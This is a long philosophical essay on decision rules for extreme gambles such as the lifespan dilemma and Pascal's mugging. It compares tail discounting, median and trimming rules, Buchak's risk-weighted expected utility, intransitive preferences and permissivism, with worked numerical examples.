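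Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, *tail discounting*. It ignores outcomes that are unusually good or bad for the gamble, rather than every outcome that is individually unlikely. In its precise form, it removes both tails of each gamble, compares the expected values of what remains, and uses the tails only to break ties. With 3% removed from each end, A and B both keep a 48% chance of $10 and a 46% chance of nothing, and the tie-breaker correctly favors B. Tail discounting also avoids the problem with Pruss's game, because it removes only the game's very best and very worst results.

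But tail discounting still has a threshold. If it removes a probability of 1 in 10,000 from each end, the woman stops accepting Omega's trades at exactly the same point as before. Tail discounting also violates independence, and according to Kosonen this leaves her open to exploitation through a series of trades.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that no repair of this kind will succeed. Some gambles consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore, so a discounter needs a procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to drop. According to Cibinel, any such procedure either gives verdicts as reckless as those of expected utility theory or produces circular preferences. He argues that this also holds for tail discounting, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

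One of Kosonen's examples shows how the rule that ignores unlikely states can lead to a circle. In it, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%.

| Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When A is compared with B, the numbers 1 and 2 can be treated as a single state. Its 2% probability is just high enough to count, so A is worth $20 and beats B. When B is compared with C, only the number 1 favors C, and the rule ignores it, so B wins. When C is compared with A, the numbers 1 and 2 lead to different results, so they count as separate states. The rule ignores both, and C wins because it pays a dollar in all the remaining cases. The rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

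Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for recklessness cause trouble only for less plausible moderate views, and that reckless people face the remaining difficulties too. This is a fair reply to someone who treats any paradox as a reason to accept every trade, but it doesn't change the point at which someone with a low probability threshold stops trading.

### When people estimate probabilities badly

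Another reason to discount tiny probabilities is that people are bad at estimating them. Someone who thinks a stranger has one chance in 10^16 of keeping a promise could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) explores this in a dialogue between Pascal, who has just lost his wallet to a mugger, and his friend Arnauld. Pascal values his wallet and each happy day at one unit each.

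In the first model, half the muggers have one chance in 10^16 of being honest and half have one in 10^20, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. The average chance is about 5 × 10^-17. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and offers enough days to make the deal look 50% better than keeping the wallet.

- If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. Given the average chance, this is worth only 0.75 units, so he should refuse.
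- If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth about 7,500 units, so he should accept.

Pascal should turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest, because a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

A second model spreads the possibilities over a continuous range. Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10^-16, give or take two orders of magnitude, and his estimates are typically wrong by three. Russell calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225. This appears to be a slip. Given that estimate, the base-10 logarithm of the true probability has a mean of −14.77 and a variance of 2.77, so the expected probability is

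10^(−14.77 + 2.77 × (ln 10)/2) ≈ 2.6 × 10^-12.

Pascal should therefore raise his estimate slightly. The true probability is probably much lower than 10^-12, but there is a small chance that it is far higher, and this chance accounts for most of the average. He should still reduce a higher estimate. For example, he should divide an estimate of 10^-10 by about nine.

The slip doesn't affect Russell's main conclusion. Allowing for errors changes how large an offer has to be before Pascal should accept it, but some offer is always large enough. The lesson is more useful for donors, who often choose between a well-understood charity and a speculative project. If they tend to overestimate the speculative project's chance of success, they should correct for that, but the right correction depends on the errors they make, and it won't generally be to treat the chance as zero.

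None of this applies to the lifespan dilemma, where Omega and the devil state every probability. If a person doubts them anyway, and thinks every ticket is equally likely to be worthless, her doubt reduces the value of the old ticket and the new one by the same proportion, so it gives her no reason to prefer either.

*Expected Value Fanaticism* describes another approach, in which a person sets aside whatever she knows will not happen and then maximises expected utility. This could justify ignoring a mugger's promise. But she could refuse the devil's last ticket on this ground only if she knew it would fail. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know that a lottery ticket will lose merely because the odds against it are enormous. If odds alone can give her this knowledge, they must start to do so at some probability, and she will keep accepting the devil's trades until she reaches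 it.

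## The case for giving more weight to the typical range of outcomes

A person who ignores improbable outcomes one at a time has to decide how finely to divide them. She can avoid this problem by ranking all possible outcomes from worst to best and giving most weight to the middle. The argument for doing so is strongest when she will choose only once. She will almost certainly live for ten billion years if she keeps the devil's tenth ticket, and almost certainly die that night if she takes his last one. The last ticket offers a far longer life on average, but she will get only one of the outcomes, very probably a typical one.

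The LessWrong post *Median utility rather than mean?* sums this up: "A median maximiser will expect to win. A mean maximiser will win in expectation." Carlsmith argues that a predictable loss isn't always a mistake, but he adds in *On expected utility part 2* that expected utility theory only makes people's choices consistent and doesn't tell them what is worth a risk. Someone who puts no limit on utility may refuse another gamble simply because she thinks her chance of survival has become too low. The independence axiom rules out that reason, so decision rules that allow it have to give up independence.

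### The median

The median of a prospect is its middle outcome. A person has at least an even chance of matching or beating it, and at least an even chance of doing no better. The economist Charles Manski studied the rule of choosing the prospect with the best median. Marzena Rostek later gave axioms for a family of rules that use other quantiles, such as the outcome a person has a 90% chance of matching or beating.

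The median rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, so people can apply it without deciding how much better a million years is than a thousand, or whether utility has a limit. It also gives a sensible answer when the expected value is infinite. In the St Petersburg game, for example, half the players win two years and the other half win at least four, so the median is between two and four years.

While a person's chance of survival is above 50%, the median outcome of Omega's ticket is the long life, and a longer life is always better. She refuses when the next trade would take her below one half:

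0.8 × 0.999999^n = 0.5, so n = ln 1.6 / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 470,003.

She accepts 692 trades from the devil. Either way, she keeps a slightly better than even chance of a very long life. The LessWrong reader who meant to stop at 79% could do so by ranking each ticket by the best outcome he has at least a 79% chance of matching or exceeding. But he would then have to regard a 78% chance of a long life as no better than certain death.

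The median rule is just as crude. Suppose a drug has a 51% chance of giving one extra happy day and a 49% chance of causing years of agony. The median outcome is the extra day, so the rule favors taking the drug. Or suppose an injured hiker will die quietly if she stays where she is, but has a one in three chance of rescue if she crawls painfully to the road. The median outcome of crawling is a more painful death, so the rule favors staying. The rule offers little protection even against Omega. If Omega offered to replace an 80% chance of a long life with a 51% chance of the same life plus one second, someone following the rule would accept.

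Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes a "maximedian" rule that gives the median infinitely more weight than any other outcome, so the other outcomes matter only when prospects have the same median. Under this rule, the hiker would crawl to the road if crawling were painless, but she would still stay put if it hurt at all.

The extra weights also bring back recklessness for anyone whose chance of survival starts below 50%. In Easwaran's example, a long life with a probability p below 50% gets a weight of tan(πp). This weight is always above zero, so a patient with a 49% chance of survival who values every year equally would accept all of Omega's trades. The person in Yudkowsky's story would stop just above 50%, but only because she started at 80%.

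### Trimming the tails

A less drastic rule cuts 5% of the probability from each end of a prospect and averages what remains. Omega's tickets all give early death a probability of at least 20%, so the bottom cut removes only early death and the top cut removes only long life. A long life with probability p then has a weight of (p − 0.05)/0.9. Someone who values every year equally keeps trading until this weight would fall to zero:

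0.8 × 0.999999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 16 / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 2,772,587.

She is left with a 5% chance of survival. Tail discounting works in almost the same way, but it uses the tails to break ties, and its defenders have much smaller cuts in mind. The tie-breaker has the same side effect as Easwaran's extra weights. If someone starts with a 4% chance, every ticket ties, so she compares the tails and accepts every trade.

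Beckstead and Thomas grant that tail discounting has one advantage over a limit on utility. In their coin toss, where bounded utility could favor 10^10 happy years over 10^80, someone who discounts the tails picks the longer life, because each outcome of a fair coin toss is too probable to fall in a tail.

The size of the cut determines where the trades stop.

| Cut from each end | Omega's trades accepted | Chance of the long life left |
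|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.38 million | 1% |
| 5% | 2.77 million | 5% |
| 25% | 1.16 million | 25% |
| Just under 50% | 0.47 million | 50% |

The last row is in effect the median rule. A larger cut preserves more of the person's original chance of survival, but it also makes her ignore more probable disasters. With a 5% cut, she would take a pill that cures a mild headache and kills one user in 25, because the 4% chance of death falls entirely within the bottom tail she ignores. With a 1% cut, she would refuse that pill but still take one that kills one user in 200, and she would accept Omega's offers until her chance of survival fell to 1%. No size of cut gives her both a good chance of surviving Omega's offers and a sensible attitude to pills.

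Trimming can even lead a cautious person to take more risk. Someone whose utility for L years of life is L/(L + 100) would normally accept five of the devil's trades. If she also ignores the best and worst 5% of outcomes, by probability, early death falls within the part she ignores for the first 51 trades, so she accepts them all. She refuses the 52nd, which leaves her with a 95% chance of survival.

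### Penalising the spread

*In conclusion* (2009), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggested another rule a few months after Yudkowsky posed the dilemma. Armstrong argued that people should maximise expected utility in nearly all their decisions, because they make so many. In one-off extreme cases, including the lifespan dilemma, he thought expected utility was "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity". In those cases he favoured penalising enormous standard deviations, as long as they are rare.

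The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically lie from the average. Armstrong gave no formula, but the simplest version subtracts one standard deviation from the expected utility. For a chance p of a life with utility U, and otherwise early death with utility zero, this gives

p × U − √(p(1 − p)) × U.

The result is above zero only if p is more than one half. So a person who values every year equally again accepts 470,003 of Omega's trades and refuses the next. With a smaller penalty, she accepts more trades. If she subtracts k standard deviations, the value reaches zero at p = k²/(1 + k²), which is 20% for half a standard deviation and about 1% for a tenth of one.

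Subtracting the standard deviation from expected utility gives a negative score to any gamble that offers less than a 50% chance of a long life and otherwise nothing. Suppose a woman is certain to die within the hour, and Omega offers her a free 10% chance of a very long life with utility U. The expected utility is 0.1 × U and the standard deviation is 0.3 × U, so the offer scores −0.2 × U. Certain death scores 0, so she turns the offer down. A longer life would not change her mind, because doubling U doubles the negative score. Her refusal violates dominance, since the offer could only have helped her.

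Armstrong would apply the penalty only in extreme cases, so a person following him could still accept a free raffle ticket. But a free chance of 10^(10^10) years of life is an extreme case, so the penalty would apply. A smaller penalty would not help either, because for any k above zero the person would refuse some free chances. She could add an exception for offers that cannot make her worse off, but she would still refuse the same 10% chance if it cost a penny.

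### Risk-weighted expected utility

These rules look crude beside the theory that philosophers most often defend as an alternative to expected utility. That theory, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, responds to risk aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion and unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory, and the lifespan dilemma involves both. Buchak's theory has the same mathematical form as one that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982 to describe how people choose, but she uses it to say how they may rationally choose.

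*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes someone who prefers 30 units of a good, such as years of healthy life, to an even chance of 100 units. Most people would allow her this preference. Expected utility theory can explain it only by supposing that later units are worth less to her. Buchak's theory can also explain it by supposing that she values every unit equally but gives more weight to the worse outcomes.

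To calculate *risk-weighted expected utility*, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome. She then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses her attitude to risk. With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², better outcomes count for less. Suppose a ticket gives early death with probability 25%, ten years with probability 50% and thirty years with probability 25%. Its value is

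0.75² × 10 + 0.25² × 20 = 6.875 years,

compared with an expected 12.5. Pettigrew's even chance of 100 units is worth 25, so she takes the 30.

The theory also makes sense of the Allais paradox, a famous pattern of choices. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents it as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
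|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People typically prefer B to A but C to D. Independence rules this out, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and in each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. If utility is the square root of the prize in millions and r(p) = p², then A is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236 = 0.992, less than B's 1, while C is worth 0.022 and D 0.012. So Buchak's theory permits both preferences.

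Even a theory that permits so much caution barely helps Omega's victim. With r(p) = p², a chance p of a long life is worth p² × U. Each of Omega's trades multiplies p by 0.999999 and so multiplies p² by about 0.999998. She therefore accepts whenever the new life is at least two parts in a million better than the old one, instead of one. If she values every year equally, she takes all 2.3 billion trades.

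Risk-weighting matters more for someone whose utility grows very slowly. If her utility is the height of Omega's tower of exponents, risk-weighting makes her stop after about 500,000 trades instead of a million, with a 49% chance of survival instead of 29%. But Omega can keep her trading by offering taller towers.

A different r doesn't change this, provided that r(p) is above zero whenever p is. If utility has no limit, then for any sure life x and any positive probability p, some life y has utility above U(x)/r(p). Then r(p) × U(y) is greater than U(x), so a chance p of y is better than x for sure, and the person is reckless. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance has to offer more than 10^26 years to beat a sure century, compared with more than 10^14 when r(p) = p.

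Buchak thinks there are limits on how cautious a reasonable person can be. According to Mogensen, she thinks someone may care about the worse half of the outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. A five-to-one weighting makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. A person with r(p) = p^2.585 meets that condition, and she too accepts all of Omega's trades if she values every year equally.

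The same reasoning applies to the other rules, because under each one a chance p of a long life is worth some weight times U. The table is for a person who values every year equally.

| Rule | Weight on a long life with probability p | Omega's trades accepted | Chance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p | All 2.3 billion | 10^-1000 |
| Buchak's, with r(p) = p² | p² | All 2.3 billion | 10^-1000 |
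| 5% cut from each end | (p − 0.05)/0.9, but never below 0 or above 1 | 2.77 million | 5% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | p − √(p(1 − p)) | 470,003 | 50% |
| Median | 1 above one half, 0 below | 470,003 | 50% |

The trades stop only under the rules that give the top tail zero weight while its probability p is still positive. If a rule reduces that weight but keeps it above zero, Omega just has to offer larger rewards. As long as the weight depends only on probability, a person who wants to avoid recklessness must let it reach zero or put a limit on utility.

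Buchak's formal theory doesn't allow zero weights. As Easwaran explains, Buchak thinks that improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better, though not necessarily in proportion to the outcome's probability. If an outcome had zero weight, improving it would make no difference, and the theory would violate stochastic dominance. Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting can avoid this by giving the tails infinitesimal weights, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. It then satisfies the most important of Buchak's axioms. But it also leads to threshold timidity, which is hard to describe as ordinary caution.

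### Weights that depend on the outcome

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, object to Buchak's theory because it violates a condition called Betweenness. If a person is indifferent between two options, Betweenness requires her to be indifferent to letting a coin choose between them. Suppose that r(p) = p² and every year counts equally. An even chance of 100 years is then worth exactly as much as 25 years for sure. If a coin decides which of the two she gets, she has a 25% chance of 100 years, a 50% chance of 25 years and a 25% chance of early death. That is worth

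0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75 years.

She would give up more than six years to avoid a coin toss between two options she likes equally. This preference is strange, and Williamson and Bottomley think philosophers have overlooked the problem.

They also complain that expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both treat risk the same way at every scale, whether someone is gambling with loose change or millions of dollars. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², for example, an even chance of L years is worth a quarter of L, whether L is one year or a billion.

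They propose *weighted-linear utility theory* instead, in which the weight depends on how good an outcome is, not on where it ranks in the gamble. One multiplies each outcome's probability by its weight, uses the results to take a weighted average of the utilities, and divides by the total weight:

value = (sum of probability × weight × utility) / (sum of probability × weight).

Suppose the utility of living L years is L and the weight given to that outcome is 100/(L + 100), so longer lives get less weight. A 50% chance of one year is then worth about half a year, but a 50% chance of a million years is worth only about 100 years. A guaranteed million years is still worth a million years.

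These weights stop the trades even though they never reach zero. A chance p of a life of any length, with early death otherwise, is worth at most 100 × p/(1 − p) years. A one-in-a-trillion chance is therefore worth less than a hundredth of a second, however long the life. At an 80% chance, the limit is 400 years. Omega's first ticket is already worth almost that much, so she refuses the first trade.

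But with these weights, the formula equals 100 × E/(1 − E), where E is the expected value of L/(L + 100). This rises whenever E does, so she makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility on the bounded scale. Her approach therefore has the same drawbacks, including the preference for the shorter life in the coin toss.

Other weights give preferences that no version of expected utility theory allows. The result in the lifespan dilemma depends on whether weight times utility has a limit. If the weight is 10/√(L + 100), which falls more slowly, the product grows without limit. The person is then reckless again, preferring a one-in-a-trillion chance of somewhat more than 10^26 years to a sure century.

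### Whether good and bad tails should count alike

The median rule and the trimming rule treat the best and worst outcomes in the same way, which follows from the argument about choosing once. If a person can disregard a one-in-a-million chance of paradise because it almost certainly won't happen, they can disregard a one-in-a-million chance of disaster for the same reason. Most people do not think this way about insurance, and Buchak's theory lets them weight the best and worst outcomes differently.

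Buchak imagines a friend whose injury may be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. If you don't know your friend's attitude to risk, Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Buchak concludes that people should be very cautious on behalf of others, including future generations. Mogensen replies that there is no known way to respect everyone's attitude to risk when a choice affects which people will exist.

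Pettigrew shows how much this difference can matter. In one of his models, a long happy future for humanity has one chance in 100,000 and is worth 10^19 years of very happy life. A long miserable future would be as bad as the happy one is good, and has one chance in ten million. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth 10^11 years of very happy life.

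Under expected utility theory, the happy future contributes 10^14 and the miserable one takes away 10^12. With r(p) = p², the happy future contributes about 10^9. Squaring the probability of avoiding the miserable future, 1 − 10^-7, gives about 1 − 2 × 10^-7, so that future takes away about 2 × 10^12. By this rule, a donor would do better to hasten a painless extinction than to prevent one. Pettigrew doesn't say whether people should accept this or reject the utilitarian values in the model.

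A donor who cuts one in 10,000 from each end of the same model ignores both the very happy and the very miserable future. Extinction remains in the typical range, so she prefers to prevent it. This fits Kosonen's argument, described in a post titled *Summary*, that tail discounting doesn't ignore extinction because extinction plausibly lies outside the tails. If she cuts 5% instead, extinction falls wholly in the bottom tail. Only the middling future is left, so she has no reason to care whether humanity survives, except as a tie-breaker.

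Treating the tails alike looks much worse when the bad outcomes are years of agony. With a 5% cut to each tail, a person would rather face a 4.9% chance of 10^80 years of agony than a 5.1% chance of one second of it. Beckstead and Thomas consider such a preference untenable, and with a smaller cut the same preference would still arise at a lower probability.

She could instead trim only the top tail and give bad outcomes their full weight. That would stop Omega's and the devil's trades and let her refuse the deadly headache pill. But it wouldn't solve the reversed dilemma, because she would still be negatively reckless if badness has no limit. With r(p) = p², she would accept about twice as many years of certain suffering to avoid the same small risk. Someone who finds that sacrifice reasonable can treat the tails differently, but anyone who finds it as reckless as taking the devil's last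 ticket needs to discount the bad tail too, and must then explain why she would ignore a small enough risk of endless agony.

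## The case for giving up a single ranking of the gambles

The responses so far put all the devil's tickets in a single ranking and disagree about which ticket comes first. Some philosophers doubt that there is a single ranking. They think the comparisons may run in a circle or leave some pairs of tickets unranked, or that several rankings may be equally rational.

### Accepting each trade but rejecting the whole

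Someone who gives up transitivity can hold both that each ticket is better than the one before it and that the last is worse than the first, the two intuitions that make the dilemma hard. Larry Temkin, the best-known defender of this position, argues that the considerations relevant to comparing two options can depend on which two they are. On his view, the ticket that offers more years is better when both are almost equally likely to work, but the ticket more likely to work is better when one is nearly certain to work and the other nearly certain to fail.

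A woman following a simple rule of that kind treats chances less than ten percentage points apart as equal and takes the longer life. When the chances differ by ten points or more, she takes the more reliable ticket. She prefers every ticket to the one before it, but she also prefers the sure year she started with to the 106th ticket, which has an 89.9% chance of working, so her preferences form a cycle.

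The model for such cases is the self-torturer, whom the philosopher Warren Quinn described in 1990. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking. At the highest settings he is in such agony that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable setting in advance and stop there, even though one more step will still look worthwhile when he arrives.

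A person could likewise plan to stop at the devil's tenth ticket, but she can't work out which plan to make from her preferences between pairs of tickets. The problem is clearest if the devil offers all the tickets at once. Under the ten-point rule, each ticket loses to the next and the last loses to the sure year, so whichever ticket she chooses, there is another she prefers.

She might instead take the option that loses the fewest comparisons. The sure year and the first six tickets tie, with 105 defeats each, and the best prize among them is a million years with a 99.4% chance, which is a sensible choice. But if the devil offers only the sure year and the first hundred tickets, no two chances differ by ten points. The hundredth ticket then beats all the others and she takes it, with a 90.5% chance of winning. The devil can therefore make her more cautious by adding 49,900 tickets that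 she would never choose. Temkin could reply that the merits of an option depend on its alternatives, but it is hard to see why these alternatives should matter.

Quinn's case also supports non-transitive preferences better than the devil's does. Because the man cannot feel any single step, one can argue that no step makes his pain worse. No one can argue that the trades in the devil's case leave the chance of survival no worse, since each one lowers it by a thousandth of its current value. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* draws a similar contrast with benefits to people. One can deny that lollipop licks, however many, add up to a close friendship, but enough small shifts in probability always add up to the difference between one certain outcome and another.

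Beckstead and Thomas accept that one could read their trilemma as an argument against transitivity, though they aren't inclined to. Barrett expects that many people would rather be reckless than give up transitivity. He also points out that some arguments for recklessness don't use transitivity, so giving it up would not answer them. Circular preferences may also leave a person open to exploitation.

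### A line that nobody can locate

Barrett keeps transitivity and holds that a large enough prize can make up for a small cut in probability only if the reduced probability is not negligible. This view is open to Wilkinson's objection, in *In defence of fanaticism*, that people who refuse long shots risk being absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. Barrett would have to explain why one trade makes the chance negligible when the trade before it did not.

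Barrett answers that "negligible" is vague, as "heap" is. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, which suggests that even a single grain is a heap. Philosophers agree that this argument fails but disagree about where. Barrett thinks the argument from single trades to the last ticket fails in the same way, so a person can reject it without identifying the faulty trade. He adds that a vague line fits people's intuitions, which favor a slightly smaller chance of a far larger prize when both chances are clearly worth considering, but not when one is clearly negligible.

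The comparison with heaps fails in an important respect. Grains can be counted exactly too, but it usually doesn't matter whether a pile is a heap. A builder who buys sand by weight never needs to know. Someone choosing between the devil's tickets is in the builder's position, because she knows exactly how much each trade lowers her chance of survival. Barrett needs to explain why the chooser should base her decision on a vague word when she has the precise figure.

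Making the line vague doesn't remove the preference that seemed strange at a sharp threshold, either. On one common account of vagueness, a statement is true if it would be true wherever one reasonably drew the line. Wherever one draws this line, there is some small cut in probability that no prize could justify. So it is true that there is such a cut, although no particular cut is definitely the one.

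A vague threshold, like a sharp one, is too low to save the person on the deathbed. Suppose the unclear cases run from Buffon's threshold down to Monton's. Then she should clearly accept every trade until her chance of survival falls to 0.01%, and there is no settled answer for the next 26,000 trades.

Allowing incomplete preferences helps more, because it doesn't require treating any probability as negligible. Suppose a woman cannot decide between the tenth ticket, which gives ten billion years with a 99% chance, and the 700th, which gives 10^700 years with a 49.6% chance. If she thought they were equally good, adding one happy day to either ticket would make her prefer it. If she still can't decide, she has a gap in her preferences. She may then take either ticket, much as someone may choose either of two careers that she cannot rank. Her stopping point is arbitrary, but she makes no mistake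 by stopping there. This is probably the best defence of the LessWrong reader who expected to stop at about 79% and said that everyone's preferences are arbitrary somewhere.

But some of the gaps in her ranking must lie between neighbouring tickets. If she definitely preferred each ticket to the one before, transitivity would require her to prefer the last ticket to the sure year. So for at least one trade, she must think that ten times as many years is not clearly worth a 0.1% cut in her chance. That may make her timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but it is easier to believe that a trade is not clearly an improvement than that it is a mistake.

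### How refusing long shots leads in a circle

Tarsney also recommends leaving room for gaps in the ranking, after arguing that nobody can consistently refuse every long shot. The argument starts from the observation that people rarely choose between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. The table adapts the two kinds of choice in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* to saving lives.

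| Choice | Safe option | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny probability | 1 life for certain | 2-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000 lives, otherwise none |
| Tiny difference in probability | 49.9999% chance of 1,000,001 lives, otherwise 1 | 50.0001% chance of 1,000,000 lives, otherwise none |

In both rows, the long shot saves one more life on average. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds the long shot reckless in the first row will find it reckless in the second. To act on that intuition everywhere, a person needs a general policy. For some sure improvement and some small probability, she must always prefer the improvement to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the outcomes are.

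This policy leads back to where it started. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 4, the sure improvement is one more happy year, and the "small" probability is 25%. That is far too high, but it keeps the table short. The entries are years of happy life.

| Prospect | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.75 |
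| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.25 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

1. Imagine a starting point that gives nothing on draw 1 and five years on the other draws. Adding a year to every result produces B. Raising draw 1 from nothing to five years produces A. The policy favors the sure improvement, so B is better than A.
2. Now start from one year on draws 1 and 2 and six years on the others. Adding a year everywhere produces C, while raising draw 2 from one year to six produces B. So C is better than B.
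3. By the same reasoning, D is better than C, and E is better than D.
4. But A gives five years for certain and E gives four, so A is better than E.

With a threshold of one in a million, the circle has a million trades. Each trade adds a year on every draw except one, when it takes away a million years. Together, the trades turn a guaranteed 1,000,001 years into a guaranteed 1,000,000.

Tarsney thinks accepting circular preferences is the least implausible way to keep the general policy, partly because the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores only differences below 10^-15 need not have any circle shorter than 10^15 steps. Tarsney still considers circular preferences too serious a drawback to justify keeping the policy.

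The argument also applies to several rules that seemed to rule out long shots. A person who ignores the best 5% and worst 5% of a prospect's outcomes, measured by probability, ranks all five prospects without a cycle, so she must refuse at least one of the trades. Her rule gives little protection against tiny differences in probability within the typical range. If her chance of a long life is about 50%, raising it by one in a million counts slightly more than under expected utility theory, because she divides the increase by the remaining 0.9.

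*Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a rule that does follow the general policy. It orders each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and compares two prospects percentile by percentile. A prospect wins if it is ahead over a wide enough range and behind only over a small one, however large the gap there. In the table, each prospect from B to E is ahead of the one above it over three quarters of the range. So if the rule lets her ignore the other quarter, her preferences form a cycle. This is awkward for anyone who hoped that attending to typical outcomes would be enough.

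### How much rationality permits

Tarsney concludes that rationality allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of recklessness and of its opposite. A person may maximise expected utility on any bounded scale that gives better outcomes higher utility, or leave some gambles unranked. She may not be reckless without limit, because that can lead her into choices certain to turn out worse than an available alternative.

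*Against Anti-Fanaticism* shows how someone with gaps in her preferences could trade along the table without going all the way from A to E. At first she has only one preference, for A over E. Whenever she makes a trade, she adopts the preference that the trade expresses. After trading A for B, B for C and C for D, she regards D as at least as good as A, and A as better than E. She therefore refuses to trade D for E.

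She avoids the certain loss but may not like the gamble she ends up with. In the version with a million draws, she starts with 1,000,001 certain years and, by repeatedly choosing the sure improvement, ends with 999,999 years and a one-in-a-million chance of getting two million instead. She has given up two certain years for that chance. Tarsney concedes that carrying the policy this far may be unreasonable, but doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

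Permissivism lets a person follow expected value exactly over any finite set of prospects, because some bounded utility function will rank that set the same way. So the devil's victim may stop after five trades or take all 50,000. Tarsney acknowledges that his view gives up the intuition that choosing such a long shot is irrational. It also gives the victim little guidance about when to stop.

### Whether reckless people have the same problems

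Barrett thinks reckless people share some difficulties with those who refuse long shots. One concerns the principle that adding the same thing to two prospects should not change which is better. In his example, adapted from Russell, a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. The first prospect saves 2 lives if the pointer lands left. If it lands right, the prospect saves 4, 8, 16 or more lives, with each number half as likely as the one before. The second prospect reverses left and right.

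The two prospects give the same chance of saving any given number of lives, so they should be equally good. We then add the first prospect to both.

| Probability | First prospect plus itself | Second prospect plus the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 lives | 6 lives |
| 1/4 | 8 lives | 10 lives |
| 1/8 | 16 lives | 18 lives |
| 1/16 | 32 lives | 34 lives |

The combination on the right is better at every level. Anyone who puts no limit on the value of lives must therefore give up either the principle about additions or stochastic dominance, whether or not they are reckless. So if a view violates the principle about additions, that is a poor reason to prefer recklessness.

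But reckless people do not share every problem. Barrett is most attracted to a rule that ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference. He compares a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives with research that has a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 lives. If there is already a 1% chance that those 10^27 lives will exist anyway, someone who trims much less than 1% of the probability from each tail of the outcomes will choose the research. Barrett's rule first subtracts what would have happened anyway, so it still favors the charity.

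If a person applies his rule to the circle of a million trades, and measures each difference from whatever she currently holds, she accepts every trade. Each one almost certainly gains her a year, and she ignores the one-in-a-million chance of losing a million years. After all the trades, she is certain to have one year less than she started with. Someone who maximises expected years refuses every trade, because each lowers her expected lifespan by about half a minute. Barrett's defence doesn't depend on this rule, and a person who refuses long shots could trim the tails instead. She would then avoid the circle, but would have to accept Barrett's verdict about the research as a drawback.

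## Whether it matters that a gamble is repeated

Many people trust expected value because of what happens over many gambles. A casino can predict a year's takings quite closely, even though it cannot predict a single spin of the wheel. Someone who gambles only once has no such assurance, which is part of the case for judging a single choice by its median outcome. The devil's victim makes 50,000 trades but gambles only once, because each trade just swaps one ticket for another and the only draw comes at the end.

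### How many plays a long shot needs

The casino relies on the *law of large numbers*. Suppose a gamble has a finite expected value and someone plays it n times, with each play independent of the others. As n grows, the probability that her average result falls within any chosen distance of the expected value approaches 1.

How large n has to be depends on the gamble. For a ticket that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, the standard deviation of the average result, as a share of the expected value, is

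√((1 − p)/(p × n)).

Getting this down to 10% takes about 100/p plays when p is small. Even a 95% chance of winning once takes about 3/p.

| Chance of the prize | Plays for a 95% chance of at least one win | Plays for a standard deviation of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| Devil's last ticket | 1.6 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
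| Omega's final offer | 3 × 10^1000 | 10^1002 |

At one play a second, the devil's victim would wait about 170 trillion years, on average, for her first win.

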